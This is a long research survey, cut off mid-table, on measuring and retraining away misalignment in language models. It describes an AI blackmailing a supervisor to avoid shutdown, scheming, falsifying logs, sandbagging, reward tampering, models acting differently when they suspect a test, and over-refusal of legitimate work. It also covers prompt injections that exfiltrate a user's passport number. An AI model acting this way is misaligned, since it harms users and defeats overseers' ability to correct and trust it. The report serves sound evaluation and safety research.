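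A shorter search also lowers the finding rate. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing a failure, cutting the budget from 20 attempts per scenario to 5 lowers the share of scenarios with a discovered failure from about 64% to 23%, even though the model is the same. The cut may be accidental, for example if a new auditor model ends conversations sooner than its predecessor did. Evaluators can catch this by recording how many attempts and turns each search used, and by rerunning the old model under the new settings.

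### Refusing or abandoning legitimate work

If retraining makes a coding assistant start fewer jobs, the number of findings will fall even if the assistant is no more honest, because it can't hide a mistake in a job it never starts.

Suppose the assistant originally finishes all of 100 legitimate tasks and hides a mistake in 30. After retraining, it abandons 40 of the tasks, citing possible risks, and finishes the other 60, hiding a mistake in 18. The finding rate falls from 30% to 18%, but the assistant still hides a mistake in 30% of the tasks it finishes, and users get less work done. Comparing only finished tasks is also imperfect, because the assistant may have abandoned the hardest ones, where mistakes were most likely. It is safer to report the share of all tasks that ended in a finding, the share completed honestly, and the share abandoned.

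Giving up is sometimes the right response. For example, one of the test scenarios described below is an impossible programming task, which an honest assistant should admit it can't do. Evaluators therefore need tasks that the model ought to complete, such as the harmless counterparts that Zhang and colleagues build for their harmful queries.

Milder forms of the same problem are easier to miss. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less prone to flattery than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model can score better on a test for flattery just by praising everything less. Evaluators can check for this by including good work among the probes and seeing whether the model still recognises its quality.

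### Test scenarios in the training data

Developers who train on a replay set contaminate it knowingly, but test scenarios can also leak into the training data by accident. Evaluators publish transcripts and scenarios, such as Petri's seed instructions, and a later model may train on web pages that contain them. A developer may also turn misbehaviour found in real use into a test and then adjust the model until it passes.

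The finding rate can fall without the model behaving better even if the training data don't contain the exact test scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models may have behaved more safely because they had learned about evaluations in training, though they never mentioned a test. If so, searching the training data for copies of the probes would miss the problem.

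A better check is to test both the old and new models on the published scenarios and on private ones of the same kind. Suppose the old model fails 20% of the time on each set, while the new model fails on 4% of the published scenarios and 14% of the private ones. The failure rate fell by 16 points on the published set but only 6 on the private set, so most of the larger fall probably comes from familiarity with the published scenarios. The old model's equal failure rates show that the private scenarios weren't harder from the start.

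Developers sometimes address this risk in their safety documents. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.) Such a claim is most convincing when outside evaluators can run their own private scenarios.

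### A model that recognises the test

A model may also behave better because it has noticed that it is being tested. If the share of such runs changes between versions, the finding rate changes too:

finding rate = (share of aware runs × failure rate when aware) + (share of unaware runs × failure rate when unaware)

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If retraining raises the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test from 10% to 60%, the finding rate drops from 27.5% to 15%. The model still behaves as before in both situations, and users, whose requests are real, will see no improvement.

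Researchers usually look for awareness of being tested by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for remarks such as "this looks like a test", which they call verbalised awareness. They then compare runs with and without such remarks. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous-task episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that whole difference, a version that was always suspicious would act unsafely about 38% less often in tests than one that never was. A larger fall in the finding rate would need some other explanation as well.

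However, a comparison like this doesn't prove that awareness caused the better behaviour. An obviously dangerous request might make a model both suspicious and careful. *SayDo* also describes an episode where the model suspected a simulation, considered that refusing might be the right answer, then decided it was probably expected to do the task and went ahead.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* measured the effect of this second kind of reasoning. The open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it inferred that a test was checking its ability to follow instructions than when it inferred that the test was checking its limits. The researchers also inserted such inferences into the reasoning of runs that had shown no awareness, and 10 of 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction. Awareness can therefore raise or lower the finding rate,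 depending on what the model infers the tester wants.

#### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used the same kind of intervention in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The study examined training meant to prevent scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while misleading the people in charge. Among other things, it measured how often a model took covert actions. In one scenario, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. In another, it had an incentive to do badly on purpose in a test of its abilities.

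*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* recounts an experiment in which researchers added remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removed them, and let it continue. These edits changed the rate of covert actions. This is stronger evidence that awareness affects behavior than a comparison of runs in which the model was naturally aware or unaware of being tested, because only the remark changes. If awareness rose during training, a fall in covert actions afterward therefore can't be credited entirely to better intentions.

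In a follow-up, *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied a broader category it calls metagaming. This covers any reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that isn't part of the scenario's story, whether or not the model has decided that it is in a test. OpenAI compared o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, with the released version. In the log scenario, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%.

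This looks like an almost perfect repair, but OpenAI states that it can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader while still acting on them. Other scenarios didn't follow this pattern. In the impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the scenario about underperforming on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

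#### Awareness that the model does not mention

If models can recognise a test without mentioning it, sorting runs by what the model writes will put some aware runs in the unaware group. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied this in six open models. They trained a simple linear classifier on each model's internal activity to tell test-like prompts from ordinary ones. The classifier did better than chance in every model, yet a judge saw no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The classifier and the judge hardly agreed on which prompts had made the model aware.

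The detector may partly have picked up differences in style or subject, because the test-like prompts came from standard benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real conversations. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested. Even so, if a model rarely mentions testing, that is clearly weak evidence that it hasn't noticed a test.

Researchers can also alter the internal activity directly, which is called activation steering. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done better on alignment tests than earlier models but mentioned being tested much more often. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppressing the internal patterns linked to test-like scenarios made the model mention testing much less and, in some cases, misbehave more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as previous Claude models. The improvement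 therefore seems to have been real, but smaller than the original test results suggested.

Later results differ on the size of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised significantly more awareness than earlier models, but with only modest effects on behaviour. The effect seems to depend on the model and the scenario, so developers can't apply a correction from someone else's study to their own results.

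### Does retraining raise awareness?

A model's awareness of being tested can rise even when it isn't trained on test scenarios. During the part of o3's reinforcement learning that OpenAI studied, the share of responses in alignment tests that explicitly mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment scenarios. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, since metagaming also grew where the length of reasoning stayed about the same. Retraining on test scenarios may also teach a model to recognise tests. Pan has argued that training on alignment evaluations caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness to rise, a claim that the next section examines.

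Open models let researchers track evaluation awareness through each stage of training. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* used 444 safety prompts and eight responses to each. Verbalised awareness of being evaluated was rare after pre-training, at about 1.2%, and rose with supervised fine-tuning. It then fell sharply when the model trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards raised it again, by about half on average across five benchmarks.

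The rise during fine-tuning probably happened because the model copied remarks about being tested from its example responses. Another model had written those responses, and on a sample of safety prompts, 21% of them contained such remarks. The later fall is harder to explain, because the preferred responses in the pairs mentioned testing more often than the rejected ones did (8% against 1.6%).

Two other studies measured awareness differently and got somewhat different patterns:

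- Heidari and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 models, using prompts about honesty. Their internal detector improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. Verbalised awareness also rose at that stage, and rose again in the final reasoning version of the larger model.
- *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) asked a model at several stages whether it was in an evaluation. The untrained base model said yes to almost everything. Fine-tuning on documents and example responses lowered the rate sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again, though not to the original level.

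In all of these results, reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning could change awareness without anyone intending to train the model on tests. So if awareness rises after a developer retrains a model on discovered failures, the failure data may not be the cause. Training a control copy without those data helps to settle this. If awareness rises equally in both copies, the rest of the training caused it.

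The rise may also have little effect on the score. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* summarises a study by Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute, in which models mentioned being tested in about 3% to 6% of responses. They refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. Even the top of both ranges would change the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point. Awareness that the models didn't mention could add to this effect, and differences between the prompts could explain part of it. To control for prompt differences, the OLMo study compared aware and unaware responses to the same question. The difference in refusals varied a lot during training but seemed to grow with reinforcement learning.

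### Making the tests harder to recognise

Evaluators can also try to remove signs that a scenario is a test and see whether the finding rate changes. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a second model to its automated audits, which checked each of the auditor's actions and sent back any that looked implausible to be rewritten. Researchers also revised the seed instructions by hand to make the scenarios more natural.

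The company tested these changes on ten models, with two different auditors and three judges. On Claude models, verbalised awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the realism check alone, and 47.3% with both. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. This similarity is mildly reassuring about the older audits, but the researchers had revised the scenarios until models mentioned testing less often, and they had no firm evidence of how much unspoken awareness had fallen.

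The changes also introduced a new error. Several models showed less unprompted initiative, a category for drastic actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that opportunities to misbehave now came later in the conversation, among ordinary material, and that some models missed them, which probably explains the drop. A developer who tested an old model with the first version of Petri and a new model with the second could mistake this drop for better behaviour. Both models need to run under the same version, and evaluators should count how often each model noticed the opportunity.

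Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism without relying on what the tested model writes. They showed a judge model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly. A rate of 50% would mean the judge did no better than chance.

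Their scenarios asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix code so that it passed an impossible test, and told it not to alter the tests. An auditor that invented all the surrounding material had a realism win rate of 4.6%. When the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a product gives its model), tool descriptions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%. The share of audits in which Sonnet 4.5 cheated didn't change significantly. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the margin of error was large.

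This suggests that test awareness wasn't hiding much cheating in these scenarios, at least for Sonnet 4.5. However, the study ran only 50 audits per setting, and the judge could still identify the test in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain a situation is real. If so, these audits wouldn't have been convincing enough to reveal the change.

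More realistic files and tools also help less when the situation itself is suspicious. In a scenario where a model learned that it would be shut down and could prevent it, using real files and tools left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%, and then adding the real files and tools raised it to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to mistake real but harmful requests for tests than to mistake ordinary coding sessions for them. For concerns such as blackmail or resistance to shutdown, evaluators may never find a scenario that is both serious enough to test the behaviour and ordinary enough that the model doesn't suspect a test.

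## What happens beyond the trained cases when misaligned behaviour is retrained away?

Researchers have tested this on real models by training away a misbehaviour they had found, then checking the model on cases that the training left out. An early example is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison, MacDiarmid, Barez and colleagues (2024). They trained language models in a series of settings where a model could earn reward by gaming the task, starting with mild cases such as echoing a user's political views. The resulting models occasionally rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, although nobody had trained them to. When the researchers retrained the models not to game the mild settings, this reward tampering became less common but didn't stop.

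The fix therefore carried over in part, but it is hard to say how much because the tampering was rare to begin with. Three studies from 2026 measure carry-over in more detail. All three come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and rely on Claude models for much of the judging, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

### Training on scenarios like the test

Kutasov and colleagues set out to remove a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In a simulated workplace described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. In one version of the scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him or let the wipe go ahead.

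A honeypot is a scenario that offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues averaged results over three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for crimes. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or with the pre-trained models they were built from. Anthropic had pre-trained both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pre-training data could not have included it.

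Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of honeypot runs. The researchers first tried training it on cases much like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal sees an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They collected responses to these scenarios and used a judge model to keep only those in which the assistant resisted. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of those responses reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%.

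Changing how the assistant explained its choice worked much better. The researchers added instructions to the system prompt while generating the responses, then removed them before training. The most effective instructions were to be open about uncertainty, object loudly to unjust rules, and leave the final decision to people. The responses then contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Some of these comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so the improvement didn't come from having more data.

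Two of the published responses show the difference. In one, generated without the extra instructions, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a competitor but spends most of its answer on its own goals and the competitor's faults. In the other, generated with the instructions, an assistant has the chance to alter performance data. It acknowledges that the comparison it faces is unfair, explains that altering the data would be falsification, and plans to object through proper channels.

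Roughly tripling this better data, from 29 million to 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), brought the rate down to about 1%.

### Giving advice instead of facing temptation

The next dataset looked quite unlike the test. In these conversations, the user has the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid complains that automated defences need human approval before they can affect more than 10% of the network, and asks what the limit should be. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks what caused an earlier blackout that an automated response set off, and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse.

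Training Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of honeypot data.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 honeypot transcripts in which the assistant resisted (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypot transcripts with ethical reasoning (29M tokens) | about 3% |
| More of the same (85M tokens) | about 1% |
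| Advice to users in dilemmas (3M tokens) | about 1% |
| The advice data without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

After this training, a model reading Kyle's emails considered blackmail as one of five options, rejected it as manipulative, and accepted the wipe as a legitimate company decision.

The change of subject was not enough by itself. As the last row of the table shows, training on the advice barely helped without the final step of preparing the data. In that step, a new instance of Claude reread each conversation next to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to follow it more closely. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

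This makes the two kinds of data harder to compare. The advice differed from the honeypot transcripts in subject, but its responses also came from a different and more elaborate procedure. The experiment shows that training on data very different from the test can efficiently fix the model's behaviour on it, but not that the difference in subject caused the improvement.

Another reason for caution about the 1% is that the honeypots weren't fully held out. None of the advice conversations were honeypots, but the researchers tried many datasets and compared them by their honeypot results, which influenced their choice of training method.

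### The held-out audit

Training on honeypot scenarios didn't reduce misalignment on a stricter check, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct. Among the versions of Sonnet 4 that the researchers compared, the one trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

After training on 85 million tokens of honeypot data, the model improved by about 95% on honeypots and not at all on the broader audit, so the carry-over ratio is near zero. A low ratio can mean that the training didn't carry over, but it can also mean that the other failures are harder to fix or that there were hardly any to begin with. The last two explanations are unlikely here, because training on the advice data did improve results on the same audit.

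Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on these synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero (a later section covers blackmail scores across released models). But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. This matches the experiments on Sonnet 4, but it is weaker evidence because Opus 4.5 is a later model of a different size and Anthropic had changed its safety training in several other ways.

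Data from the same models give little support to Pan's argument that training on alignment evaluations made Sonnet 4.5 more aware of being tested, though they don't rule it out. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, which draws on that model's system card, reports that Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Yet Opus 4.5 had no honeypot-like prompts in its training, and Anthropic had also removed some parts of that training that had accidentally encouraged such remarks. Haiku 4.5, which was trained on honeypot-like prompts, mentioned tests more often than either. If honeypot data were the main cause, Opus 4.5 should have mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did.

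### How training on the test can hide a problem

A model's blackmail in a simulated office alerted Anthropic to a possible gap in its safety training, nearly all of which was then ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that a scaled-down version of that training only slightly reduced misalignment in a small model. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on behaviour it learned in pre-training. If so, the same gap could also cause misaligned behaviour in many situations nobody had tested.

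Training on honeypots removes the behaviour that would reveal a problem without fixing the problem itself, which is why Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky as well as ineffective. Other failures can remain after a model stops blackmailing. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched new scenarios and found that later Claude models interfered with work without permission, though the models reported this to the team.

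The objection doesn't apply to the narrow faults for which Kutasov and colleagues endorse direct training, such as a single jailbreak. Test cases for such a fault can cover almost everything the developer wants to fix, so there is no wider failure for the test to detect. The developer should still test the retrained model on variations of the jailbreak, because attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues got past defences trained on known attacks.

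### Does the improvement survive more training?

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on data that contained no conversations, only invented articles about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. None of it was written around blackmail or the other honeypots, yet in one series of experiments, training on a large collection of it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Developers usually keep training a model after one fix, though, and later training can undo the improvement.

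They then prepared four versions of a small model, three of them trained on such documents, and put all four through reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout, on both the honeypots and a light version of the automated audit. This is encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately chosen training tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, where the reward depends only on whether the code works, would be a harder test of the fix.

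The original reinforcement learning tasks were mostly harmful requests with little or no system prompt. The researchers also tried adding tool descriptions, which the model never needed, and more varied system prompts, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. Honeypot scores then improved somewhat faster. The effect was small, but it suggests that a model can learn to treat safety as applying only in plain chat, and that even fairly superficial variety in the training data helps counter this.

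The researchers note that most of their experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and that other developers may get different results with their own data and training methods. They can't fully explain why documents taught the constitution better than chat did. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating, and they don't think their audits can rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

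### Ten failures and a search for fixes

Kutasov and colleagues studied one family of failures in depth, while Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered ten, using much smaller open models. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for fixes. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. Five agents worked on each failure and could see one another's results.

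Each failure's score came from three to five benchmarks. The agents knew their names but never saw the test questions, and they couldn't train on answers from a stronger model. The researchers hid one more benchmark per failure from the agents throughout.

They measured progress as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

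Training that raises a model's rate of good behaviour from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The failure rate falls from 60% to 30%, so for pass-or-fail tests this measure is the same as the relative reduction defined earlier. To combine several benchmarks, the researchers took the geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

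| Failure | Gap closed on scored benchmarks | What the hidden benchmark changed | Size of larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations | 2× |
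| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against a source | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback | 2× |

The percentages are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of between 44 and 221 attempts, and some of those will have done best partly by luck. The hidden benchmarks avoid this problem because they weren't used to pick the best attempt. For all ten failures, the method that did best on the scored benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

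Chen and colleagues then ran Petri audits in which the auditor invented new scenarios for the same failure. The retrained models did better than those without retraining on almost every failure, whether the conversations lasted one, three or five turns. This is the cleanest test in the study because nobody had used the audit results to choose a method.

Audit improvements varied much more than benchmark improvements. Chen and colleagues give detailed audit scores for two failures, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 10. The score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to the safest possible score. The score for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only about 28% of the way. On their benchmarks, the two methods closed similar shares of the gap, 79% for prompt injection and 82% for deception. Dividing the audit share by the benchmark share gives a carry-over ratio of about 1.1 for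 prompt injection and 0.34 for deception, though these ratios are rough because the scales differ.

The same audits suggest that the last bit of optimisation may add little. For deception, a mid-ranked method did as well in the audit as the top-ranked one. One of the lowest-ranked methods, which had improved slightly on every scored benchmark, scored 8.1 in the audit, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. The researchers tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they treat the pattern as a question for further study.

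Chen and colleagues took the training method that had worked on a small model and applied it afresh to larger models, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size and sometimes from a different developer. The improvement held in each case. This suggests that the method isn't tied to one model, but it doesn't show how far any single retrained model's good behaviour extends.

They also tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following to check for lost ability. All the chosen methods passed, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the sample was too small for the check to reliably catch a drop of that size. Unlike Kutasov and colleagues, they didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning.

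### What happens with only one benchmark

Part of the success on hidden benchmarks came from scoring several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search for a prompt-injection fix with only one scored benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

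This is a shallow fix produced under controlled conditions, even though the agents had never seen a test question. A developer can keep every test case out of the training data and still end up with a fix that works only on one style of test, by choosing among methods based on their scores on it.

The researchers then did the same for jailbreaks on a larger scale, with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap on its own team's benchmark, depending on the team. On the three tests that a team hadn't been scored on, the winner's average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the three tests measures whether the model still answers harmless questions, so a small average could combine a gain in safety with a loss of helpfulness.

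Making the model refuse more was often the easiest way to raise a score. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed the check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. In the worst cases, the retrained model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without the refusal check, the search would have rewarded the overcorrection described in the previous section.

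### Side effects on other concerns

Fixing one kind of failure can also make another worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, took 108 open models that had been fine-tuned to misbehave and applied seven methods that train a model to give similar answers to related questions. The training generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, which a developer testing only for reward hacking would have missed.

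Chen and colleagues looked for such trade-offs by having agents work on ten failures at once, using two larger open models and somewhat different lists of failures. One audit rated every submission on all ten. For the smaller of these models, 116 of 340 submissions improved on all ten failures, as did 141 of 227 for the larger. Willingness to help with harmful projects was the most likely to get worse. It did so in 135 of the 340 submissions, though seldom by much.

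So the ten failures can improve together when all of them count towards the score. The experiment gives weaker evidence about what happens to a failure that nobody is scoring, which is what a developer most needs to know. The main conflict was again with helpfulness. The top submission for the smaller model scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests.

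A final experiment applied the approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap measured by an audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 attempts. The result shows how quickly a search can raise an audit score, but it's unclear how the model would do on an audit that the search hadn't used.

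### How far away were the held-out tests?

Zhang and colleagues used A3, their automated retraining system, on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak that combines several tricks in one request. On sycophancy queries from categories held out of training, the retrained model failed 5.3% of the time, close to their target of below 5%. It was overly defensive on only 1.1% of the harmless queries.

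They also ran a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers, and the rate fell from 68% to 42%, a relative reduction of 38%. That is a real improvement, but a developer who had seen only the 5.3% rate on the set-aside categories would have thought the problem nearly solved. Both tests lay outside the training data, but the set-aside categories came from the same query generator as the training data, while the benchmark was written by people with a different idea of what sycophancy looks like.

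Another comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that unfamiliar test queries aren't always harder. They trained a version of the model on jailbreak prompts from a simpler procedure, so its training data came from neither the validation categories nor the set-aside ones. It failed on 19% of the validation queries but only 12.7% of the set-aside queries. At least for jailbreaks, the supposedly distant set-aside queries seem to have been easier, which would make any fix tested on them appear to carry over well.

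A3 also worked less well on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, which easily lost general ability during retraining. To prevent this, the agent filled 85% of the training data with ordinary material, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over 2 points.

Chen and colleagues also claim that their fixes carried over for all ten failures, but their tests differed in how far they moved from the training cases. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising, so it amounted to fresh probes of the same kind. The test for prompt injection took a much larger step, from ordinary text prompts to acting as an agent with tools. The Petri audits changed the scenario and format for every failure but kept the type of misconduct the same. Of the tests in these three studies, the broad audit used by Kutasov and colleagues was probably the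 most demanding, because it also covered misconduct unlike anything in the honeypots. It was the one on which honeypot training made no difference.

The studies broadly agree that training aimed at a single test mostly improved results on that test, even when the researchers had kept the test's own questions out of the training data. Improvement spread further when the training had to satisfy several different tests or taught the model reasons that also apply in other situations.

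The two studies differ on what a developer should change. Kutasov and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning in most of their experiments and got large gains from better responses. When Chen and colleagues restricted their agents to supervised fine-tuning for sycophancy, the agents closed only 4.5% of the gap when they could build their own data and 6% with only public data. The figure rose to 18.7% when the agents could also use self-distillation, in which a model under pressure from a user learns to match the answers it gives without that pressure. With no restrictions it was 26.4%.

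The disagreement may come from differences between the models. Sonnet 4 could write thoughtful ethical advice and then learn from it, whereas the sycophancy experiment used a 2-billion-parameter model that had to supply its own examples. Chen and colleagues also ran each condition once and compared the results only on the scored benchmarks, so their experiment shows which methods raise a score but doesn't test whether the improvements carry over to cases beyond those benchmarks.

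These tests all move away from the training data, but failures can also remain close to it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmful security advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Presenting the advice as educational material seemed to prevent this, since the model showed no misalignment on a standard set of questions. But when the researchers set the same questions in a security training class, which resembled the training data, the misalignment rate was 11.6% overall and 29.8% for a question about the model's wishes. When they instead trained the model on its own responses, they found no misalignment with or without the classroom setting.

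## Do repeated rounds of attack and retraining produce general resistance?

Developers have run many rounds of probing and retraining against prompt injection, a failure in which a model follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email or other material it reads. For example, the model might send the user's passport number to a stranger.

In adversarial training, an attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail, the developer trains the model to handle them properly, and the attacker tries again on the retrained model. Developers hope that attackers will eventually run out of attacks that work, but attackers may instead move on to something the training didn't cover, as they did against most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested.

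### Twice as long to find a failure

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of the full loop, on a simpler problem than prompt injection. The task was to continue a short story without injuring any of the characters. One model proposed the next sentence, and a second model, a classifier, was meant to reject it if somebody got hurt. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

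The researchers ran three rounds, each with a different kind of attack. In the first, contractors wrote failing examples by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 reworded those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They kept the total at 166,210 training examples so that later classifiers didn't have more data than earlier ones.

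They then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one failure (95% intervals in brackets):

| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

An ordinary test would not have shown this improvement. Of about 100,000 new story continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier let through only two or three of those.

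Some of the resistance was general. Contractors using the tool took longer to break each successive version of the classifier, although only the last version had been trained on attacks made with the tool. Training on earlier kinds of attack had therefore helped against a later kind. The attacks that beat the final version worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that they mostly exploited old weaknesses that the training hadn't fixed.

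Still, doubling the time makes little difference to a patient attacker. If failures turn up at a steady average rate, the chance of finding one within an hour with the tool falls only from 99% to 90%. The figures also depend on who was attacking. The failures that contractors found in the final classifier tended to be borderline, such as a sentence that implied a death. When Ziegler and colleagues used the tool themselves, they found more serious failures involving direct injuries, partly because they had different ideas about where to look.

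### Gemini under fixed and adaptive attacks

Google's experience with its Gemini models shows how much the result can depend on the attacker. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google prepared Gemini 2.5. The company used automated attacks to produce many thousands of successful injections, paired these with responses in which the model ignored the injection and finished the user's task, and trained the model on the pairs. It also used reinforcement learning.

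The first test used 1,799 saved prompts containing injections designed for Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. The prompts involved five tools that the adversarial training had left out, so the fix appeared to carry over to new settings.

The researchers then reran the attack programs against Gemini 2.5. In one scenario, the attacker sends the user an email and tries to make the model email the user's passport number back. In the other, the attacker shares a calendar event and tries to make the model copy the number into the event. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. An attack counted as successful only if the model made the harmful tool call. Each rate below is for a program's best single injection, tested on conversations the program hadn't seen. The last column shows the carry-over ratio defined earlier.

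| Attack program | Email, 2.0 to 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 to 2.5 | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
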